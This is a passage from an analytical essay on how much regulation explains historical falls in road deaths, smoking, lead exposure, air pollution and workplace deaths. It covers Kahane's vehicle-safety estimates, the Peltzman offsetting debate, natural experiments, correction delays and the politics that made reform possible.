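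A better method is to work out how much of a fall each cause produced. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, did this for deaths among people travelling in American cars and light trucks. In 1960, 28,183 people died, or 4.26 per 100 million miles. In 2012, 21,696 died, but the distance travelled was four times as great, so the rate was 0.82 per 100 million miles, 19% of the 1960 rate.

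Kahane estimates that safer vehicles, including the greater use of seat belts, would by themselves have brought the rate down to 44. Everything else would have brought it down to 43. The two figures multiply, because each cause can only prevent deaths that the other has not already prevented. Out of every 100 deaths, safer vehicles leave 44, and everything else leaves 43 percent of those 44:

0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19

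The two reductions, 56 and 57 percent, can't be added, because they would total 113 percent. Nor is there a single correct way to divide up the 81 deaths avoided. Vehicles account for 56 of them if counted first, but only 24 if counted last, when they take the rate from 43 to 19. Since the two reductions are almost the same size, it is reasonable to say that vehicles and everything else contributed about equally.

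Kahane calculated the effect of "everything else" by dividing 19 by 44, not by measuring it separately. If he overestimated the benefits of safer vehicles and the true figure was 55 rather than 44, everything else would have brought the rate down to 35.

The figure of 44 comes from dozens of evaluations of individual devices, most of which compared vehicles built just before and just after a device arrived. Kahane illustrates how he combined them with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards:

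1. Steering columns that absorb energy cut deaths by 12.1 percent, which leaves 879.
2. Lap and shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, which leaves 510.
3. Air bags cut those by 25.3 percent, which leaves 381.

He then worked backwards from the official records. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with air bags, about 619 others must have survived because of the three devices. He repeated this for every recorded death, with an extension for the years before 1975, and got a total of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012.

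That total assumes that each device works about as well on the road as it did in the evaluations, and that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without it. It also counts equipment that no law required. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), which covers the federal vehicle standards from 1968 to 2019, attributes 63 percent of the dollar benefits to the standards and 37 percent to equipment that carmakers adopted voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* nevertheless credits the standards with all of the more than 860,000 lives estimated to have been saved in that period. If the same split applies to lives, the standards saved about 540,000. The true number could be higher, because "voluntary" includes changes that carmakers made in anticipation of a rule, such as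 the steering columns of autumn 1966.

Kahane's yearly figures also show how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 46 percent in the decade after the 1966 act, but it would have fallen by 41 percent without any of the safety equipment. This is because baby boomers were growing out of their most dangerous driving years, more women were driving, and traffic was moving onto Interstate highways, which have about half the death rate of other main roads. Most of the benefit from safer vehicles came after 1984, when states began requiring people to wear the seat belts already in their cars. The number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988.

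### Do safer cars encourage worse driving?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks when a crash is less likely to hurt them, because they weigh the time they save by hurrying against the harm a crash could do them. He used earlier trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the 1966 rules, and found no overall benefit, because fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

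A short calculation shows how much worse people would have to drive. If equipment cuts the risk of dying in a crash by a share *e*, drivers cancel the benefit when they crash

1 / (1 − e)

times as often. Engineering studies in Peltzman's day implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the new equipment, so 20 percent more crashes would have been enough. To cancel the 56 percent reduction that Kahane found for 2012, drivers would have to crash about 2.3 times as often. Complete cancellation was conceivable in 1975 but is very hard to believe now.

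Peltzman's theory also predicts more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who face the riskier drivers but get none of the protection. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that data Peltzman had left out contradicted him. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-ran the same model on richer data and found little or no such effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the equipment's benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

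State seat-belt laws provide a cleaner test because they took effect in different years. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared states from 1983 to 2019. Deaths inside vehicles fell by 5 to 9 percent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most versions of the analysis, though they did in some that gave more weight to populous states.

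Peltzman's theory still has some support. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Mannering, Maheshri and Winston, 2006) found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant sign of riskier driving, but also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. Kahane's total is therefore probably somewhat too high. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the theory, and says the size of the effect is still in dispute.

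### Natural experiments

Comparing a country with others does not always show how much of a fall was due to reform. Road deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States between 1979 and 2002, and by 46 to 51 percent in Britain, Canada and Australia, according to Science Serving Society, a road-safety website. But those countries were reforming too, so they can't serve as the unaffected group that a natural experiment needs to show what would have happened without reform.

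The effect of removing lead from gasoline is particularly hard to isolate, because the catalytic converters that led the United States to phase out leaded fuel also removed other harmful pollutants. *The social cost of leaded gasoline* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2019) isolates the effect of lead by studying motor racing, which was exempt from the ban on leaded fuel. In 2007 two large American racing organisations, NASCAR and ARCA, switched to unleaded. They changed nothing else about the fuel and kept racing at the same tracks at about the same times of year.

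They compared changes over time in places near the tracks with changes elsewhere. Suppose yearly deaths per 100,000 elderly people fell from 5,000 to 4,600 near the tracks and from 5,000 to 4,700 elsewhere. The fall of 300 elsewhere estimates what would have happened near the tracks anyway, so the remaining 100 is attributed to the change of fuel. Constant differences between the places, such as in poverty or old lead paint, don't affect the result.

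Actual death rates followed this pattern. According to the American Economic Association's *Removing lead from auto racing* (2021), elderly people in counties with tracks died at nearly the same rate as those in comparison counties before 2007, and at a clearly lower rate afterwards. Neighbouring counties also improved, but by less, as one would expect if airborne lead was responsible.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. Hollingsworth and Rudik value the deaths avoided at $2.2 billion a year, or more than $1,100 for each gram of lead. At the peak in the 1970s, American gasoline contained nearly 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. At $1,100 a gram, the damage would have been about $200 trillion a year, several times what the American economy now produces in a year. Either a gram did much less harm when people already had a lot of lead in their blood, or the estimate is too high. The study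 is good evidence that removing lead saved lives, but it is not a reliable basis for calculating how many lives the national phase-out saved.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 created another natural experiment. It set a national ceiling for particles in the air, and factories faced strict new rules only in counties above that ceiling. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone compared changes from 1971 to 1972 in those counties and in counties just below the ceiling, and found that particles and infant deaths fell more in the regulated counties. They estimated that each 1 percent cut in particles reduced infant mortality by about 0.5 percent, and that roughly 1,300 fewer babies died in 1972 as a result.

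Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone worked with Carlos Dobkin on a similar comparison for adults and found little sign of fewer deaths. Adults may still have benefited, but much of their risk comes from decades of earlier exposure, which a year or so of cleaner air can't undo. Newborns have no such history, so a quick effect is easiest to detect in them.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, explained to Congress why safety inspections are hard to evaluate. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had a serious accident. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injuries usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look effective. Inspectors also make firms keep better records, so reported injuries can rise while actual injuries fall.

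Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency avoided the problem of selection by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 that inspectors had not visited, each in the same industry and region as its match and, where possible, with a similar number of employees. They counted workers' compensation claims rather than using the firms' own injury logs, to avoid the problem with record-keeping.

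Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces than at the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. Allowing for chance, the plausible ranges are roughly 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the benefits appeared to last at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4 percent of them had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others.

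The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of those firms may have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. A Department of Labor review therefore rates the evidence as "moderate". Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later study of federal inspections that OSHA had assigned by lottery. The team found that each inspection prevented about 9 percent of serious injuries over the next five years, which supports the Californian result.

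Inspections alone still explain little of the national decline. American inspectors make about 100,000 visits a year, and the country has more than 7 million workplaces. If each visit goes to a different workplace and cuts injuries there by 9.4 percent for five years, about one workplace in 15 benefits at any time, and injuries nationally are only about 0.6 percent lower. The true effect is probably larger, because inspectors favour big and dangerous workplaces and some employers make improvements in case an inspector comes. The study could not measure that deterrent effect, or the benefits of rules that employers would have obeyed without inspections.

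### Estimates that shrank

Early studies of a reform often find larger effects than later ones, as happened with smoke-free laws and heart attacks. In 2002 the city of Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places and workplaces for six months, until a court suspended the ban. Local doctors and the researcher Stanton Glantz found that 24 people from the area went to hospital with heart attacks in those months, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of other years. This 40 percent fall amounted to only 16 people, and allowing for chance, they estimated that the fall could be anywhere from almost zero to 32.

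Later studies covered far more people. Researchers in Scotland reported a 17 percent fall in admissions for heart attacks and similar conditions at nine hospitals after the national ban of 2006. In England, a study of every emergency admission for a heart attack found a fall of 2.4 percent after the 2007 ban, or about 1,200 admissions in the first year. Many English workplaces had already gone smoke-free by then, which may explain part of the difference. Kanaka Shetty and colleagues used national American records and found no significant fall. They also found that in individual small areas, large rises in heart attacks after a ban were about as common as large falls.

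This may explain why the early estimates were so high. If hundreds of towns pass a law, heart attacks will drop sharply in some of them by chance, and researchers are more likely to study and publish those cases. Smoke-free laws still protect people from a known carcinogen and probably prevent some heart attacks, but far fewer than 40 percent of them.

Estimates for other reforms have been revised in similar ways. Anderson and colleagues first estimated that weaker seat-belt laws, under which police need another reason to stop the driver, cut deaths by about 4 percent. The effect nearly disappeared with a newer statistical method. After Dublin banned the sale of smoky coal in 1990, researchers reported that deaths had fallen by 10 percent from heart disease and 15 percent from lung disease. A later comparison with the rest of Ireland found that heart deaths had been falling just as fast where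 there was no ban, so only the improvement in lung disease still appeared to be due to the ban.

### Which corrections reform explains best

The removal of lead from gasoline has the clearest link to reform. Nearly all American gasoline contained lead until the emissions rules of the 1970s, so the decline that followed did not continue an earlier one.

Americans had smoked more and more for half a century before the health warnings, so the later decline in smoking was also a reversal of the earlier trend. It is harder to say which measures caused it. Many people quit because of what researchers had discovered, without any law, and taxes, advertising rules and smoking bans overlapped. Theodore Holford and colleagues have modelled the combined effect of all tobacco control, so they don't have to separate the effects of each measure.

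For acid rain, the trading programme accounts for about two-thirds of the early cuts in sulphur dioxide. The case for crediting reform with the fall in London's smoke is weaker, since many households would have switched from coal to gas and electricity anyway, though probably later.

Reform clearly reduced road deaths, but it caused only part of the fall. If safer vehicles account for about half of the fall in the death rate, and federal standards for about 63 percent of that half, then required equipment explains roughly a third of the whole fall. Drunk-driving laws, speed limits and better roads add to reform's share, but nobody has measured well by how much.

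The overall fall in deaths at work is the hardest to attribute to reform. The evidence for reform is convincing in the individual cases of railway couplers, coal mine explosions and the 1969 act, but electric power, lower job turnover and the move to safer jobs also lowered the national rate over the same decades. Pinker reports that Americans' death rates fell 95 percent at work and 96 percent in cars, but these are two of the corrections that owed much to causes other than reform.

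## Counting the harm done before correction came

Pinker's figure of a 95 percent fall compares an American worker's risk now with that of a century ago, so it doesn't count the people who died while the risk was falling. The CDC puts mining deaths on the job between 1911 and 1997 at about 103,000, roughly 285 times the reported toll of the Monongah explosion. About 16,600 of those deaths came in the first five years. The total excludes deaths from lung disease.

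Delay caused fewer deaths than this total, because measures available at the time would have prevented only some of them. At the 1996–97 death rate, a workforce of a million miners would have had about 250 deaths a year in 1911–15 instead of 3,329. But no law could have achieved that rate with the equipment of the time.

### 17.7 million deaths from smoking

Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*, estimate that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012. Those deaths came after 14 years of published warnings, and the count starts in the year of the Surgeon General's report. They also estimate that tobacco control prevented another 8.0 million early deaths. Their method had four steps:

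1. From national surveys, they worked out how many people born in each year since 1864 smoked, had quit or had never smoked at each age.
2. They combined national death rates with studies that had followed smokers and non-smokers, to get a death rate for each group.
3. They counted the deaths above the number expected if smokers had died at the rate of people who never smoked.
4. They repeated the calculation with invented smoking histories, in which tobacco control never began. As Holford and Clarke (2012), in *Development of the Counterfactual Smoking Histories*, explain, the main inputs are the rates at which people start and quit.

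Suppose that among 100,000 men of a certain age, 1 percent of those who never smoked die each year, compared with 1.5 percent of former smokers and 2.5 percent of smokers. If 30 percent smoke and 30 percent have quit, smoking causes 600 deaths a year. If, without tobacco control, 55 percent would have smoked and 15 percent would have quit, smoking would have caused 900. Tobacco control therefore prevented 300 deaths that year but not the other 600.

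The benefits of tobacco control arrived slowly. It prevented 11 percent of the expected deaths in the first decade and 48 percent in 2004–12, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014). Long-term smokers who quit in 1965 kept part of their extra risk for years, and teenagers who never started would mostly not have died of smoking until decades later.

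The estimate of 17.7 million deaths from smoking is firmer than the estimate of 8.0 million deaths prevented, because it depends on how people actually smoked rather than how they might have smoked without tobacco control. Holford and colleagues give a range of 7.4 to 8.3 million for the deaths prevented, but it covers only the alternative histories they thought plausible. *Averted lung cancer deaths due to reductions in cigarette smoking* (Islami, Nargis and colleagues, 2025) cites another model that gives just 2 million for 1965–2014. That model assumed policies stayed as they were in 1965. Holford's team assumed no tobacco control at all, so they probably credited tobacco control for many people who quit simply because they had heard that smoking causes cancer.

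Islami and colleagues estimate that the decline in smoking prevented 3.9 million American deaths from lung cancer between 1970 and 2022. When they instead assumed that death rates would never have risen above their observed peaks, the estimate dropped to 2.2 million. Most of the difference concerns women, whose smoking peaked later and at a lower level than men's, and nobody can know how many more women would have started smoking.

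Both of Holford's figures may be too low for a different reason. 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, points out that the team used 1999 estimates of smokers' relative risk, which understate the danger.

### 824 million IQ points

Most of the harm from lead was not fatal. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824,097,690 IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each.

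National blood surveys began in 1976, so the researchers had to reconstruct blood lead for earlier years. They compared children's blood lead with the country's use of leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993, and fitted a separate curve for each of seven ranges of blood lead. For the share of children below 5 micrograms per decilitre, the curve is

share = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)G + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)G²

where G is the year's use of leaded gasoline. They then put in the figures for 1940–75 to estimate the missing years. Finally, they multiplied the number of people in each range by the IQ loss that a pooled study of children in several countries implied for it.

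The curve fits the survey years closely, although its lowest value is an impossible minus 2 percent of children. A more serious problem is that gasoline may have affected blood lead differently in 1950 and 1980. By 1980, for example, decades of exhaust had left lead in city soil. McFarland and colleagues reply that in many countries, blood lead rose with gasoline use about as much as it later fell.

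A nine-digit total implies far more precision than this method can provide. It is better reported as "roughly 800 million", and even the 8 is uncertain. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, put the worldwide cost of lead's effect on young people's intelligence at $3.4 trillion a year, but their estimates ranged from $780 billion to $4.9 trillion under other assumptions. Such estimates could be too high, because poverty can make lead look more harmful than it is, or too low, because blood tests miss past exposure. Chen and colleagues cite five studies based on natural experiments that found larger effects on cognition than ordinary comparisons of the same data did.

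An average loss of a few IQ points can greatly increase the number of people with very low scores. Americans born in 1966–70 lost an estimated 5.9 points on average. If IQ scores follow the usual bell curve and everyone lost the same amount, the share of people scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3 to 5.4 percent, or about 650,000 more people in that group of 20.8 million.

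The same researchers have since extended the method to mental illness. In *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025) attribute 151 million extra mental disorders to lead, about one for every two Americans, though one person can have several. This estimate is much weaker than the one for IQ. The researchers assume that lead caused the differences found in earlier studies, and Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans' mental health* adds that those studies were small and may not represent the whole population.

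Estimates of deaths from lead have changed even more. The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 0.9 million deaths worldwide to lead in 2019. MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden* reports that Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million for the same year from heart and circulatory disease alone, with a range from 2.3 to 8.3 million. The World Health Organization now cites an estimate of more than 3.5 million for 2023. Lead has moved from 18th to eighth place among risk factors for death, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, mainly because scientists have revised their estimates of how badly it damages the heart. Gasoline accounts for only some of these deaths, since people are also exposed to lead from paint, batteries and other sources.

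### A century of London fogs

For most of the period when Londoners burned coal, nobody regularly measured the smoke. Hanlon therefore used the dates of fogs, which trapped smoke over the city, and compared deaths in foggy weeks with deaths in other weeks. From this he estimated that fogs caused at least one in 200 deaths between 1866 and 1965.

If London averaged 60,000 deaths a year, fogs killed about 30,000 people over the century, more than seven times the official toll of the 1952 smog. This estimate leaves out people whose lungs deteriorated over years of breathing ordinary smoky air. Hanlon also found that smoke was deadlier when measles and tuberculosis were common. As those diseases declined, fogs became less deadly, so part of the harm disappeared before Parliament did anything effective about smoke.

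### How long correction took

The dates from the five case histories give these delays:

| | First credible warning | First effective measure | Delay (years) | Delay on other dates | Years from measure to halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway coupling | 1880s | 1893 | About 10 | | 8 or fewer |
| Fatal injuries at work | 1889–90 | 1908–11 | About 20 | | 22 to 62 |
| Black lung | 1936–42 | 1969 | At least 27 | 138 | About 30, since reversed in central Appalachia |
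| Silica in coal mines | 1974 | None in force | 52 so far | | |
| Road deaths | 1942 | 1968 | 26 | Over 40 | 40 |
| Smoking | 1950 | 1967 | 17 | 14 to 28 | 50 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925 | 1975 | 50 | 10 | 5 to 16 |
| London's coal smoke | 1880 | 1956 | 76 | 3 | About 14 |
| Acid rain | 1967 | 1995 | 28 | 21 | 12 |

The median delay is 27 years, although several depend heavily on which warning counts as the first. Leaded gasoline, for example, could have a longer delay than the table shows. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* reports that doctors in Brisbane noticed in the early 1890s that lead harmed children's nervous systems, thirty years before GM put it in gasoline.

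Harms corrected after a short delay could still kill many people. Smoking had one of the shortest delays but killed far more Americans than road crashes or mining accidents did, because tens of millions of people smoked and the resulting diseases took decades to appear.

### Removing lead ten years earlier

Suppose the United States had started taking lead out of gasoline in 1965, the year of Patterson's paper, instead of 1975. As a rough approximation, each group of children would then have had the blood lead of the group born ten years later. McFarland and colleagues' figures give the following result:

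| Born | People in 2015 (millions) | Above 5 micrograms as children | Above 5 if lead had gone ten years earlier | People spared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 20.8 | 100% | 99% | 0.2 |
| 1971–75 | 20.3 | 100% | 73% | 5.6 |
| 1976–80 | 20.1 | 99% | 37% | 12.5 |
| 1981–85 | 21.6 | 73% | 24% | 10.5 |
| 1986–90 | 22.2 | 37% | 13% | 5.3 |
| 1991–2005 | 64.5 | 15% | 4% | 7.1 |

About 41 million people would have stayed below 5 micrograms, nearly a quarter of the 170 million who exceeded it. This estimate is too high to the extent that blood lead also fell because of changes to paint and food cans, which would not have come any sooner. But it leaves out children who would still have exceeded 5 micrograms, but by less.

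An earlier start would have been harder, because without catalytic converters to protect, the government would have had to act for health reasons alone.

### What societies could survive

American society withstood the deaths from smoking. Smoking killed 17.7 million people between 1964 and 2012, but the life expectancy of a 40-year-old man rose by 7.8 years over the same period. Holford and colleagues attribute 2.3 of those years to tobacco control.

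Most of that benefit went to people who had not yet fallen ill. Reform came too late for those who had already died, and it has not restored the intelligence lost by people who grew up with leaded gasoline. McFarland and colleagues expect the total loss among living Americans to be about 709 million IQ points in 2030. That is lower than the 2015 total, mainly because many of the people exposed as children will have died.

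But the long delays did not destroy the means of correction. In the 1970s, scientists could still study lead, courts could rule on it, and Congress could pass laws. A permanent loss of human influence might destroy those means, so the historical record is stronger evidence that societies can act late than that it is safe to do so.

### The cost of false alarms

Acting early also has drawbacks, and some warnings turn out to be wrong. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine influenza, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, in about one in 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 people. The following year, Congress required health warnings on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder tumours in rats. It dropped the requirement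 in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume includes a review of 88 supposed false alarms. The reviewers accepted only four as genuine false alarms, including swine influenza and saccharin. They examined cases that critics had already singled out, not a sample of all warnings, so four in 88 is not an estimate of how often warnings are false. Some of the 88 cases were also still unresolved.

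Whether to act on an uncertain warning depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that it is right, the harm *L* that acting now would prevent if it is, and the cost *C* of acting. Acting now is worthwhile on average if

p > C / L

In 1985, the EPA estimated that the benefits of the final limit on lead in gasoline would be about three times its cost. At that ratio, the limit was worth adopting even if there was only a 40 percent chance that the benefits were real. Some of the benefits, such as savings on car maintenance, did not depend on the health evidence, so the limit would have been worth adopting even if the chance that lead was harmful was lower than that.

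A government can limit the harm from a false alarm by choosing measures it can easily reverse, such as warning labels. The harm may still outlast the measure, as the backlash against the ignition interlock did.

If the harm is permanent, *L* can be so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. That reasoning would support acting on nearly any claim of permanent loss, however weak the evidence, so anyone who uses it still has to give good reasons for their estimate of *p*.

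## Identifying what made correction possible

Societies greatly reduced all five harms, though often after decades of delay. People usually suggest three reasons: the harm was measurable, the victims were identifiable, and the opposition was not concentrated in a few organised parties. If these conditions made correction possible, they should help predict which other harms a society will correct.

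### Why a list of successes is not enough

Suppose all five corrected harms were measurable. That would mean very little if nine in ten serious harms are measurable, because five picked at random would all be measurable 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If only three in ten are, the pattern would occur by chance about once in 400 times. Testing whether a condition matters therefore also requires checking whether it was missing from harms that were not corrected.

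*Public Good Prevailed* (Isaacs and Schroeder, *The American Prospect*, 2001) compares successful American campaigns on lead, road safety, smoking and fluoride in drinking water, but no failed ones. The campaigns had four elements in common: scientific evidence that could withstand attack, advocates willing to risk their reputations, help from the press, and laws, often federal ones. All four are plausible, but leaded gasoline already had determined critics and plenty of press coverage in 1925, and it stayed on sale for decades.

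That example suggests a way to find failures within the five cases. In each case, the same harm continued for years in the same country before it was corrected. A condition already present in those years can't by itself explain why the harm later fell. The table compares the cases on the three usual conditions and four others.

| | Deaths at work | Road deaths | Smoking | Leaded gasoline | Smoke and acid rain |
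|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes for accidents, late for dust disease | Yes | Yes | National blood data only from 1976 | Yes |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | Few, until non-smokers objected | Only workers who made the additive | Hardly any |
| Unconcentrated opposition | No | No | No | No | Only for household smoke |
| Provable cause | Yes for accidents, late for dust disease | Yes, after crash research | Yes | Yes, but disputed into the 1980s | Yes |
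| Affordable substitute | Yes, safer equipment | Yes, safer car parts | No | Yes, other ways to raise octane | Yes, cleaner fuels |
| Enforceable rule | Yes for accidents, not yet for silica | Yes for cars, less so for drivers | Yes, taxes and indoor bans | Yes, limits on refiners | Yes, from 1956 and 1995 |
| Opponents divided or paid | Yes, many firms wanted predictable costs | Partly, insurers fought carmakers | Late, when growers and manufacturers fell out | Yes, GM changed sides and refiners split | Yes, grants and free allowances |

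Of the possible explanations for why correction succeeded, a lack of concentrated opposition fits the cases worst. Railways, mine owners, carmakers, tobacco companies, additive makers and power companies were all organised, and all of them lost. London is the only partial exception, because the main obstacle there was millions of households that liked their coal fires.

Scattered opposition isn't necessarily easier to overcome than opposition from an industry. No major industry stood to lose from fluoridation, and trials in four communities had already cut tooth decay by 40 to 60 percent. But in the 1950s opponents linked it to a communist plot, and some towns rejected it.

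### How reformers beat organised opponents

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study how agencies really worked because he doubted the theory of "capture", in which regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. He sorted policies by who pays and who benefits. The examples here come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*:

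| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Unleaded gasoline, safer cars and acid rain controls all belong in the top right cell, where reform looks least likely. Melnick, a political scientist who has written on environmental law, explains that this is because each person who wants clean air gains only a little from a rule, while a small number of companies bear the costs. The 1985 lead limit had an estimated first-year cost of $600 million and benefits of roughly three times that. This works out to a benefit of about $7.50 for each of 240 million Americans and a cost of $3 million for each of some 200 refineries. A refinery therefore had much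 more reason to hire a lawyer to fight the limit than a member of the public had to write a letter supporting it.

Wilson's answer was the *policy entrepreneur*, someone who takes up the cause of people who are not organised. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to get attention and makes opponents seem to oppose something everybody values, such as children's health. Ralph Nader fits this description almost perfectly, and GM supplied the scandal. But Wilson's theory rests on a loose set of cases. DeLong notes in *Models of Regulation* that Wilson's book covers nine regulatory programmes, which Wilson acknowledged he had not selected in any particular way.

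Scandals also do not reliably lead to reform. The Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, an interview with the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, describes their record of producing policy change as mixed, especially in the United States. The tobacco industry's leaked documents caused an enormous scandal in 1994, but four years later the companies and their allies in Congress defeated a strong anti-smoking bill.

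Splits within industry seem to have mattered more. GM helped to end leaded gasoline by breaking with the additive makers. But between 1974 and 1977 it joined the other carmakers to defeat a rule requiring air bags or automatic belts, according to a history summarised by NCJRS, a US Justice Department library service. The rule didn't take effect until the late 1980s, though public anger about the ignition interlock also contributed to the delay.

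Governments could also pay opponents to accept a reform. British taxpayers covered most of the cost of replacing coal grates, and Congress gave power companies free allowances. Payment suited London especially well because household smoke was a case of majoritarian politics. Nearly everyone would both pay for the reform and benefit from it, so ministers worried more about voters than about lobbyists.

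Mining was different because the miners were few and had a union, so both they and the mine owners were organised. A strike played the role that a policy entrepreneur played in other cases.

### Why smoking policy went further than gun control

*Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson, 1999) compares the American movement against smoking, which succeeded, with the one against guns, which came closer to failing. Nathanson interviewed activists and studied archives from both movements. Both products were popular and glamorous, both campaigns began around 1970, and both faced rich opponents with allies in Congress.

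Gun violence easily meets two of the three usual conditions for correction. Officials counted 17,527 gun homicides, 18,765 gun suicides and 1,356 fatal gun accidents in 1994. The victims over the years included John and Robert Kennedy, Martin Luther King and John Lennon. Even so, the rate of gun homicides had doubled since the early 1960s, and the first major federal gun law after Lennon's murder in 1980 loosened the rules.

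Part of Nathanson's explanation is that the danger of smoking was more credible than the danger of guns. Scientists agreed that cigarettes were harmful, but researchers disagreed about whether guns caused violence or deterred it. In 1993, 42 percent of Americans said that a gun made a home safer, whereas few people ever thought a cigarette protected them. Campaigners then presented smoking as a harm to others. Between 1974 and 1987, the share of Americans who believed that smoking harmed non-smokers rose from 46 to 81 percent. Much of that increase came before the Surgeon General accepted the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer in 1986.

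The anti-smoking movement also had better local organisation than the gun control movement, whose groups gained members after each famous shooting and then lost them. In 1971 Clara Gouin, whose father had died of lung cancer, started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in her living room in Maryland. A local lung association lent her a mimeograph machine and a mailing list. Her budget never exceeded $10,000 a year, but by 1974 the group had 56 American chapters, and by 1993 more than 500 communities had restricted smoking. The American Prospect quotes a former tobacco lobbyist admitting that the industry "could never win at the local level".

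Tobacco control and gun control differed most in their opponents. The tobacco industry paid for "smokers' rights" groups that lacked credibility, and it gradually lost the loyalty of American tobacco farmers by importing more leaf. The National Rifle Association had a large, committed membership across the country. Nathanson credits the gun laws of 1993 and 1994 largely to the association's mistakes, especially a quarrel that drove away the police. Gun laws were also easier to evade, because people could buy a gun in a state with weak rules and take it to a stricter one.

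This suggests the usual condition is nearly backwards. A few companies with a lot to lose are dangerous opponents, but reformers can sometimes split them or buy them off. Millions of people who oppose a reform on principle are harder to deal with.

Two movements are a small sample, and they differed in many ways. According to Amenta (2010), some scholars credit movements with most important political change, while others think they rarely have much influence. The outcome also wasn't final when Nathanson wrote. American gun deaths per resident fell in the late 1990s but were back at about their 1994 level by 2021.

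### Does it help to know the victim?

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether people care more about identifiable victims, using a very weak form of identification. In the laboratory, some participants lost their money and others could share theirs. People gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than when they were about to draw it, although the givers learned nothing about the recipient either way.

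In a later and much more famous experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14.

The effect has not held up well:

- In 2016 the researchers Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of just 0.05, which means that identification explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in helping. After Maier and colleagues adjusted for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the correlation was 0.002.
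- Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their attempt as a failure to replicate.
- Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that Rokia's version had a photograph and a story, while the other had bullet points and no picture. In two experiments with about 2,000 people, they found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many.

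Donating is different from voting, however, and research on support for policies has produced different results. Hart and colleagues cite earlier work in which Americans supported welfare programmes less after a story about one poor person than after statistics on poverty, perhaps because they blamed the person.

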